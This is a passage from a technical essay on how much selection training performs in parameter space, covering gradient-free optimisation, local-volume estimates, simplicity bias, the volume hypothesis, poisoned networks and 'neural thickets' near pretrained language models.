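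Working RNA molecules are common for a similar reason. Only some positions in the chain have to match, and extra letters can often go in between harmlessly. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the frequency of several kinds at about 1 in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences.

The experiment measured one fairly undemanding function, so it does not show how common proteins are that do something harder, such as speeding up a particular reaction. The result also does not mean that blind search is easy. "Getting function from randomness is hard," Szostak says in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

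### Gradients and trial and error

Gradient descent gets far more from each step than any of these searches. For a network with n weights, it calculates n slopes, one for each weight, at a cost only a few times that of running the network. A gradient-free method has to estimate the way downhill from scores alone. A common version picks a random direction z in parameter space, moves the weights w a small distance ε each way along it, and compares the losses:

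slope along z ≈ (L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)) / 2ε

The search measures the slope along one random direction, z, and then takes a step downhill along z. This measurement gives one slope, whereas the gradient gives n, one for each dimension. The steps point the right way on average, but when n is large, almost all of each step is at right angles to the gradient, as in Fisher's model.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, calculate that the average squared length of the estimate is n times that of the true gradient. Unless something is known about the shape of the loss, the method has to take steps n times smaller to be sure that the sideways movement doesn't cancel the gain. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, had already found that such methods usually need at most n times as many steps as gradient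 methods when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). According to *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), no method that relies on scores alone can do much better than a factor of n in general.

For a model with 13 billion weights, a factor of n would turn 625 gradient steps into about 8 trillion. Malladi and colleagues trained such a model on a range of language tasks in 20,000 gradient-free steps, only 32 times the 625. Gradient-free training came within one percentage point of gradient training, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It did much worse on some of the others, scoring 70% against 84% on one test of whether a claim follows from a text. The method also worked with models of up to 66 billion weights.

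Their explanation is that the effective dimension can replace n. Sideways movement raises the loss only where the loss curves upwards, and in trained networks the loss seems almost flat in most directions. They measure the effective dimension, which they call the effective rank, by adding up the curvature in all directions and dividing the total by the largest curvature in any one direction. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others have a curvature of one millionth, the effective rank is 1,100. They prove that if this number stays low around the current weights, the slowdown is proportional to it rather than n.

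The earlier *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions* (2017) also avoids the full factor of n when few of the variables matter. The number of function evaluations its methods need then grows only with the logarithm of n.

Whether low effective rank is the real reason remains uncertain, because measuring it in a large language model takes too much computation. The gradient-free method worked only when prompts made the new task resemble what the model had learned in pretraining, so the result does not apply to an untrained network. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It examines changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights and finds that the error of a gradient-free step depends on the number of random directions sampled and the number of possible outputs, but not on n.

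The kind of score still matters. When Malladi and colleagues replaced the usual graded loss with plain accuracy, a smaller model's result on sorting questions by type fell from 94% to 69%, but its result on judging whether film reviews were positive hardly changed.

Related methods, called evolution strategies, test a batch of randomly altered copies of a model and move the original towards the better ones. Researchers used to think they needed thousands of copies per step, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results with 30, even for models with billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the training, all 30 altered copies were worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

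This is possible because random changes of a given scale all have nearly the same length in a high-dimensional space. Each altered model therefore loses about the same amount from curvature, and the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. The method averages the 30 changes, giving positive weight to those that scored above the batch average and negative weight to the others, which cancels part of the sideways movement. It compares the altered models with each other because testing each one against the original would have given the same answer all 30 times.

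Dailey and colleagues estimate that the model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement. They take this as a sign of how much random change a language model can absorb. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the same drift as a danger because it can move a model far from its pretrained weights with little progress. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from known downhill directions.

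### Where the information comes from

A target is easier to reach when each step of the search supplies more information about it. In the weasel program, that information came from Dawkins, who typed in the phrase. In the protein experiment, Keefe and Szostak chose the target, and proteins passed the test if they bound to ATP. In a language model's pretraining, the information comes from the people who wrote the text and the developers who selected it and chose the loss function.

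A search can get plenty of feedback and still reach the wrong target. If a programmer mistypes the stored phrase as METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEEVIL, the simplified search still takes about 105 rounds but ends at the mistyped line. Montañez proves a similar limit for a given search method with a fixed scoring rule. If the target is a single point, the rule can give the average guess a 50% chance of success for at most two possible targets, however large the space.

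Gradient descent gets enough information to bring billions of weights to a low loss. The prediction about AI depends on how much of that information is about good values and how much is about other things that also lower the loss.

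## How small a part of parameter space does a trained network occupy?

A trained network is a single point in parameter space, and a point has no volume. But small changes to the weights often barely change the network's behaviour, so the point lies inside a region of practically equivalent networks. The smaller this region is, the more precisely the weights must be set.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines the local volume of a network as the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in the region around it where behaviour is nearly the same. The draw uses the distribution from which developers take the starting weights for training, typically a bell curve centred on zero. Ordinary volume works less well because it can be infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so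 the weights attached to them can take any value without effect.

To decide what counts as "nearly the same", Scherlis and Belrose use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions departs from another. If the original network gives an outcome x the probability p(x), and the altered network gives it q(x), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where Σ means adding up over all outcomes. It is zero when the predictions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the original network gives two possible next words a 50% chance each, and the altered one gives them 57% and 43%. The divergence is then about 0.01 nats, which is the limit that Scherlis and Belrose set for the average over a sample of texts. They count only networks that one can reach from the original in a straight line without exceeding the limit on the way.

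### Measuring a region along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose adapted a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2020. Start at the trained weights, pick a random direction, and move outwards until the divergence reaches the limit. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. Then repeat this for many directions. The area of an irregular flat shape around a point is π times the average of r², and in n dimensions the formula becomes

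volume = volume of a ball of radius 1 × average of rⁿ

For the bell-curve version, the calculation also allows for how likely the points along each direction are.

The formula is exact for an average over all directions, but a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand directions almost always gives a result that is far too small. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends only 1% farther than in another contributes more than 10^130,000 times as much to the average. Nearly all of the volume therefore comes from extremely rare directions, which a random sample misses.

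For example, suppose an oval region in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 unit from its center along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times that of a ball of radius 1. A line from the center in a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit it to about 1.4 units before it leaves the region. An estimate based on that distance gives a volume of roughly 10¹⁵⁰ balls, about 850 orders of magnitude too small.

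To correct for this, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions, where the weights can move further, more often than others and divide each result by a factor that compensates for the extra sampling. This is equivalent to squeezing and stretching the coordinates until the region is rounder. If the region were a perfect oval and the stretching exactly right, every direction would give the true volume. They find the flat directions using Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that keeps records of how steep the loss has been for each weight.

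The corrected method can still underestimate the volume, but it is very unlikely to overestimate it by much. The chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. So when two versions of the method give different estimates, the larger one is almost certainly better.

### The figure for Pythia 31M

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would land within 0.01 nats of it with a probability of about

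1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

This is 1 in a number with 360 million zeros, about the same odds as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Multiplying 360 million by log₂ 10, or about 3.32, gives roughly 1.2 billion bits of selection, compared with 133 bits for the line from *Hamlet*.

That is about 39 bits for each weight, although a computer can store a weight quite precisely in 32. The figure may be higher partly because training moves some weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution, which lowers the probability of the whole region. The true region may also be larger than estimated. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, so their volume estimates are best read as lower limits on the local volume.

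The choice of 0.01 nats has a fairly small effect. In the paper's tests, making the limit ten times stricter added about n/2 zeros, where n is the number of weights. For Pythia 31M, that is about 15 million zeros on top of 360 million.

The figure also covers only the region around one point, so it leaves out the equivalent networks made by rearranging the units in a layer. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orderings, but counting the orderings of even 40 such layers would remove only about 100,000 of the 360 million zeros. Other networks may behave like Pythia 31M without being rearrangements of it, and nobody knows how much volume they add, so the probability of drawing Pythia's behaviour at random is unknown.

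### Flat directions and low-loss paths

Another measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast a region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value. For small c,

V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each halving of the tolerance costs λ more bits of selection. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a circle of area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight doesn't matter. The region is a strip of width 2√c, and λ is one half. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, and flat directions make it smaller. Doubling λ therefore gives a kind of effective dimension.

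In practice, researchers find values below half the number of weights. Scherlis and Belrose instead found that local volume shrank as if no direction were flat. They suggest this is because KL divergence is a stricter test than loss, or because the bell curve limits how much flat directions can contribute. Their method could also be responsible, because almost every random direction mixes flat and curved ones, so the radius along it shrinks with the square root of the tolerance even when many directions are flat.

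Some flat directions follow from networks' architecture. In many common architectures, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that this alone makes the ordinary volume of the region infinite.

Researchers have also found paths of low loss between separately trained networks, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. A straight line between two such networks often passes through regions of higher loss. Suppose two networks are identical except that two units in a layer have swapped places. Halfway along the line between the networks, both units have the same averaged weights, so the network loses the difference between the units. A curved path may avoid this problem, but the straight-line definition of local volume excludes such paths. Networks in a connected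 low-loss region all fit the training examples but can differ in how well they handle new data.

### A count that wrongly predicts memorisation

A network generalises if it does well on examples outside its training data, and overfits if it does well only on the training examples. Counting the possibilities suggests that nearly every network should overfit.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, illustrate this with a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function here is a complete list of answers, one for each pair, so the number of functions is

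19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly, so the training data remove only 4,267 of the 430 million zeros in the total number of functions. Of the functions that remain, only about one in 10^(185 million) gets more than half of the other problems right. If training picked a function at random from those that fit the data, the network would have essentially no chance of learning to add.

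Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems. The count also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more of the bad functions, but Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalise better. They use the example to argue against a similar count of the goals an AI might have.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives every function the same probability, and neither random weights nor training does that. Several readers of the essay made this point in reply, noting that more weight settings produce simpler functions than complicated ones.

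### Simple functions get more of the space

The parameter-function map is the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. A single unit is enough to show how uneven this map can be. Suppose the unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, and this unit can compute 14 of them. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve, about 28% of draws produce a unit that always outputs "no", and the same share produce one that always outputs "yes". About 1.5% produce one that outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1. Although each is a single function, "always no" occupies 19 times as much of parameter space as the function that requires both inputs to be 1.

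Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a larger case. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

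P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

By this formula, the most common function takes up about 1% of parameter space, whereas each function would take up a fraction of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all had equal shares. The high-probability functions were all simple by a compression measure, as the bound Dingle and colleagues derived from the coding theorem predicts. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. From the formula, the group estimated that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can't reveal anything much rarer than one in 10 billion.

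However, a typical random network need not compute a simple function. By the same formula, the 2⁶⁴ most common functions, a tiny fraction of the total, occupy about half of the space, and all the rest occupy the other half. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while the probability of each falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These effects cancel, so random weights are about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity.

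They also tested whether this bias causes networks to generalise. In one type of network, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the simplicity bias, so they could vary the bias without changing the rest of the design. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test. When the correct function was simple, the network with the usual bias did well and the one with the weakened bias did much worse. The weakened bias still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but that was not enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. When the correct function was complicated, both networks did badly.

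Simplicity bias therefore helps only if the data have a simple pattern. Standard image datasets seem to have one, and larger networks trained on them behaved similarly. The group adds that much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other inductive biases, which arise during training.

### Guess and check

According to the volume hypothesis, simple functions that generalise well fill most of the parameter space that fits the training data, so almost any method that fits the data should find one. The most direct test, which Chiang and colleagues named "guess and check", is to draw random weights until a network fits all the training examples, then test it on new ones. Researchers compare the result with that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent on random batches of examples.

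Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found strong agreement between SGD and random sampling. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and tested them on 100 others. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as even or odd. A few tens of these labellings accounted for 90% of the results across a million training runs, and the same few tens accounted for 90% of the results from random sampling. The average error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random sampling.

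Sampling random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the group estimated the results with a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Actual random sampling is feasible only for tiny data sets. A network that answers at random fits 16 yes-or-no examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in about 4 billion.

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check itself and concluded that it generalises about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the same starting weights as in the original work, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check 82.8%. But those starting weights were so large that the slopes became tiny as soon as SGD fitted the data, and training practically stopped. With standard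 starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Widening the network improved accuracy for SGD but not for guess and check.

In this test, most of the networks that fit the data were clearly worse than the ones SGD finds. But guess and check, which uses no gradients, still scored far above the 50% we would expect from counting functions.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a limited number of measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data, whereas earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. They also proved that, at least for one basic kind of network, guess and check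 improves with depth and eventually becomes perfect.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the conflicting results depend partly on the amount of data. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They explored parameter space with a random walk instead of random guesses. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and they could work out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk must avoid it. The table shows their basic network's accuracy at sorting new images into ten categories.

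| Images | Number of training images | Typical network that fits them | Network trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% |

SGD's advantage shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images. After that the trend was less regular, and SGD was still ahead at 600 images in every network tested. Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that used more data and a different way of estimating volume. In many of its examples, the typical network that fitted the data did as well as a carefully trained one or better, though in one example the typical network's advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability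 in a neural network* (2022), which studied a very small network, also found that the largest regions with low training error had very high test accuracy.

These results support a limited form of the volume hypothesis. A network's design gives much of parameter space to functions that generalise, which explains why counting functions fails to predict generalisation, but gradient descent often adds a further bias. All the direct tests used networks and data sets that are tiny by current standards.

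### Poisoned networks

Researchers can deliberately make networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else. They can do this by adding examples with wrong labels to the training set, or by rewarding the network for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, such "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks lay close in parameter space to those that ordinary training passed through.

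Huang and colleagues found that poisoned networks occupy much smaller regions of parameter space. Fan and colleagues repeated this with standard datasets of digits and photographs. Adding mislabelled examples amounting to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the region noticeably smaller, though there were a few exceptions among the photographs when few mislabelled examples were added.

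Scherlis and Belrose saw the same effect in an image network with 3.4 million weights. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger local volume than the normal network, because its conflicting training objectives slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below the normal network's. They could detect the difference using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

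A smaller volume makes sense because a poisoned network has to store the wrong answers as well as fit the ordinary data, which requires more precise weights. But the smaller volume doesn't prove that volume keeps ordinary training away from such networks, because ordinary training also never rewards the wrong answers, so no gradient leads towards them in particular.

### The strong and basin versions of the volume hypothesis

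The strong version of the hypothesis is that training draws networks from what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. The probability density at weights w would then be proportional to

starting density at w × e^(−L(w))

where L(w) is the total loss on the training data. Two networks with the same loss and the same starting density would be equally likely, so a kind of solution could be favoured only by taking up more space. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks.

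It fails on small scales, inside a single valley of the loss. Suppose the loss curves ten times as steeply in one direction as in another, and training starts from a round cloud of points. The posterior would be about three times narrower in the steep direction. Gradient descent pulls points in faster along that direction, so the ratio between the cloud's two widths grows exponentially and can soon reach the thousands.

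Random noise in the steps could correct this. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample in the Bayesian way if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Even a method with the right kind of noise would take unrealistically long to visit every region of a large parameter space.

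The basin version concerns only which low-loss region training reaches. A region's basin is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. This version says that the chance of ending in a region is proportional to the probability of starting in its basin, whatever happens inside. For gradient descent without noise, this is true by definition. Researchers can measure regions around trained networks, but these may be a poor guide to the size of the basins, which may be far larger. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the starting points directly, which would give almost exactly the probability that training produces a given behaviour.

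They also split the question into two parts. For two groups of networks, A and B, that both fit the training data,

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

where density means how much more likely training is to land at a typical point of the group than a random draw would be. The strong version requires the second factor to be 1 when the losses are equal. A weaker version requires only that the first factor matter more. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that the second factor can be large when there are only 16 training images.

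### How the amount of data changes the volumes

A network with a large region can still do poorly on new data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and compared the sizes of their regions using only the loss on the 1%. All the networks fitted those 600 images. The networks trained on the 1% had the largest regions and the worst accuracy on new digits, while those trained on the full set had much smaller regions and were far more accurate.

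Adding data shrinks nearly all the regions, but it shrinks those of networks that generalise poorly much faster. Once the training set is large enough, a network that generalises well can have the largest region left, and gradient descent finds it. The best networks also fitted the 600 images, but training didn't find them because they took up too little of the space that fitted those images.

The pattern did not hold in two artificial tasks, one with points arranged in a spiral and one with arithmetic on remainders. In these, the networks that training found had smaller regions than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind may together occupy more of parameter space than a few larger ones. Measuring the region around a single network can't show whether they do.

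## What does pretraining change?

Random weights have essentially no chance of behaving like even a small language model. After pretraining, however, small random changes to a large model's weights often raise its score on a particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) call the region around such a model a thicket because it is dense with models that do better on some task. Other researchers have since questioned how substantial these improvements are.

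### Solution density

Solution density is the share of random changes to a model's weights that improve its score on a task by a given margin. If θ stands for the weights and s(θ) for the score, the solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = P(s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m)

where ε adds a separate random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these measurements. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 50 out of 500 altered copies answer at least 65% correctly. The solution density for a margin of five percentage points is then 10%.

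Gan and Isola tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models at sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of altered copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Finding such a copy on Countdown therefore took 3.6 bits of selection for the smallest model and 0.7 for the largest. The share also rose with size when copies had to beat the original by a set margin, not just match it.

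The better models take up the same share of parameter space as they did before pretraining. Random draws succeed more often because they now start from the pretrained weights.

In Fisher's model, a random change helps at most half of the time, so the model does not fit a result in which 64% of changes help. Gan and Isola's maps of the scores suggest an explanation, which is that small models seem to sit on a local peak, where most changes hurt, while large models seem to sit in a valley with higher ground nearby.

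A well-trained model can have models nearby that are better at a particular task, because pretraining lowers the average loss over many kinds of text, and the weights that minimize this average may not be the best for any one task. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two tasks have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is w² + 1, which is lowest when w is 0. Moving w to 0.5 cuts the first task's loss from 1 to 0.25 but raises the second's from 1 to 2.25.

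Real models show a similar trade-off. Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They then calculated

D = 1 − average correlation between the rankings for two tasks

D is 0 if the altered models rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if their rankings on different tasks are unrelated. D rose steadily with model size, and the changes that most improved performance on one task tended to worsen it on others, so most of the altered models are specialists.

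A random change that had a 60% chance of improving each of seven unrelated tasks would improve all seven only 2.8% of the time.

### Three regimes in a small experiment

To find out when thickets form, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. The network sees the start of a curve, predicts the next value, appends it to the input, and repeats. After training, they made 1,000 copies of the network, each with a different random change to its weights, and checked whether any copy could continue a particular straight line.

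Without pretraining, none of the copies came close. Small changes to the random weights hardly affected the predictions, and larger ones made them more varied but produced no good continuations. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime, where a search needs some guidance, such as a gradient.

Pretraining the network on a mixture of straight lines, waves, square waves and other shapes produced the thicket regime, where the altered copies continued the line in many different ways, each resembling some kind of curve from the training data. A few of the copies continued it well.

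After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network continued the line almost perfectly. Randomly altered copies of it did nearly the same, so random changes had nothing left to improve. The paper calls this the plateau regime.

In this experiment, a thicket formed only after varied training. Gan and Isola don't know whether variety also causes the thickets in language models.

### RandOpt

If good specialists are common near a pretrained model, guessing might be enough to find them. Gan and Isola tested this with a method they call RandOpt:

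1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, and add a small random number to every weight of each copy.
2. Score each copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50 copies, and return their most common answer.

RandOpt uses no gradients and tests each copy independently, so a large enough cluster could test all 5,000 at once. Gan and Isola compared it with evolution strategies and with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which use gradients over hundreds of steps to make rewarded answers more likely. Every method had the same computing budget for training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights.

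| Task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Olympiad problems | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| Programming | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Ordering a story | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 |
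| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

RandOpt did best on five of the seven tasks, but it took a vote over 50 answers per question, while the other methods used one answer. When Gan and Isola added voting to the other methods, all three reached about 79% on Countdown, and evolution strategies overtook RandOpt on the olympiad problems with 44.7%.

RandOpt depends on pretraining. It scored close to zero with untrained networks of every size, and it did not improve GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights. In their abstract for a 2026 machine learning conference, Gan and Isola give insufficient training and small size as reasons why good solutions can be scarce. The gains levelled off for the largest models and numbers of guesses, so the method may not produce skills far beyond those of the original model.

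### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Some of RandOpt's gains come from formatting. The test program for GSM8K only reads the answer after a set marker, so it marks a correct answer elsewhere as wrong. With a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion weights, RandOpt answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from questions that it had answered incorrectly. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

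Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They obtained similar gains without changing any weights. For each copy of the model, they drew one random number for every word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, and added it to that piece's score at every step. The copies therefore had identical weights but scored words slightly differently. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RandOpt.

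They also tried voting alone, by sampling 50 answers from the unaltered model. The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Original model, vote among 50 answers | 92.1% | 77.7% |
| RandOpt, best 50 of 5,000 copies | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Random word preferences, best 50 of 1,000 copies | 90.7% | 81.3% |

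For this model, voting accounts for most of the gain. Gan and Isola had measured only 66.8% for voting alone on Countdown, which made RandOpt look much stronger by comparison. The two groups may have sampled answers differently. Selecting the best copies matters more when the original model is weak. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, voting alone reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt.

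Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains don't require better models nearby in parameter space, though such models may still exist. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, whereas solution density was highest at 32 billion. Voting also can't explain the solution density measurements, because each altered copy was tested alone. But an altered copy may do better for shallow reasons. By treating a change in the weights as a simple shift in the word scores, Dufour and colleagues correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which the model's first choice of word changed.

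A single copy improves on the original model much less than a vote among copies does. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports a RandOpt run with 1,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model on Countdown. The original scored 15.5%, the best copy 18.9%, and a vote among the top 20 copies 50.1%. With a smaller model on MATH-500, the copy that did best on the 200 selection questions did slightly worse than the original on new questions.

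One reason is that some copies are just lucky on the selection questions. In one run, Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 candidate models by their selection scores. Near the top of the ranking, these scores climbed from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%.

They also tried a guided search that used earlier scores to choose the next candidate. With 200 candidates, it matched or beat the best of 1,000 random copies in most of their tests, so using earlier scores still helps even near a pretrained model.

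### How few numbers training needs to change

Researchers knew before RandOpt that it takes only a small change to adapt a pretrained model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied how many numbers further training really needs to adjust. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where v is a short list of d numbers and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. Training could adjust only v. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score that ordinary training achieves.

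For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, the intrinsic dimension was about 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions. Larger models usually had a lower intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller version from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling during pretraining, even though the model wasn't trained on those tasks. Cendra and colleagues report that a more recent method, TinyLoRA, reached 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model.

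Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied what such small changes do in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They began with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a large model with fewer resources. LoRA freezes each grid of weights W and adds a correction ΔW, the product of two thin grids. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a rank-8 correction needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

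If z is the list of numbers that reaches W for a given input, and μ is the average of z over many inputs, the correction adds

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second part varies. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, keeping only the first part preserved 85% of the gain from LoRA, and removing it preserved 61%. The shares add up to more than 100% because either part alone can produce much of the gain.

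Gröger and colleagues then trained a constant part directly, using a shift adapter that adds one fixed vector (a list of numbers) after each layer, whatever the input. It reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. On one Qwen2.5 model, it needed about 40,000 trained numbers, while LoRA needed 9.2 million.

A constant vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to each one. Any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen network, so Gröger and colleagues conclude that the network already had the ability and the vector activated it.

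Arbitrary rules test this conclusion because pretraining can't have supplied them. Gröger and colleagues trained models on a letter cipher and on a lookup table that paired words at random. The constant part of LoRA alone preserved 74% of the gain on these rules, the least for any kind of behaviour. It preserved 88% for traits such as answering in a particular language, and 92% for familiar operations such as repeating the last word of the input. However, a shift adapter trained directly on the arbitrary rules did as well as LoRA. Its vectors must have stored the rules, so a constant vector can also teach a model something new.

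Different abilities form at different times in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at 15 points in its training. In the version saved after 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a shift adapter raised accuracy at sorting texts from 0.57 to 0.86. But on science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens.

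### Short descriptions that use a pretrained model

These results have a common explanation in terms of conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object when it can use something else for free. The second edition of a textbook takes a long program to print from nothing. A program that can read the first edition needs only the corrections. In symbols, K(x | y) is the complexity of x given y, and

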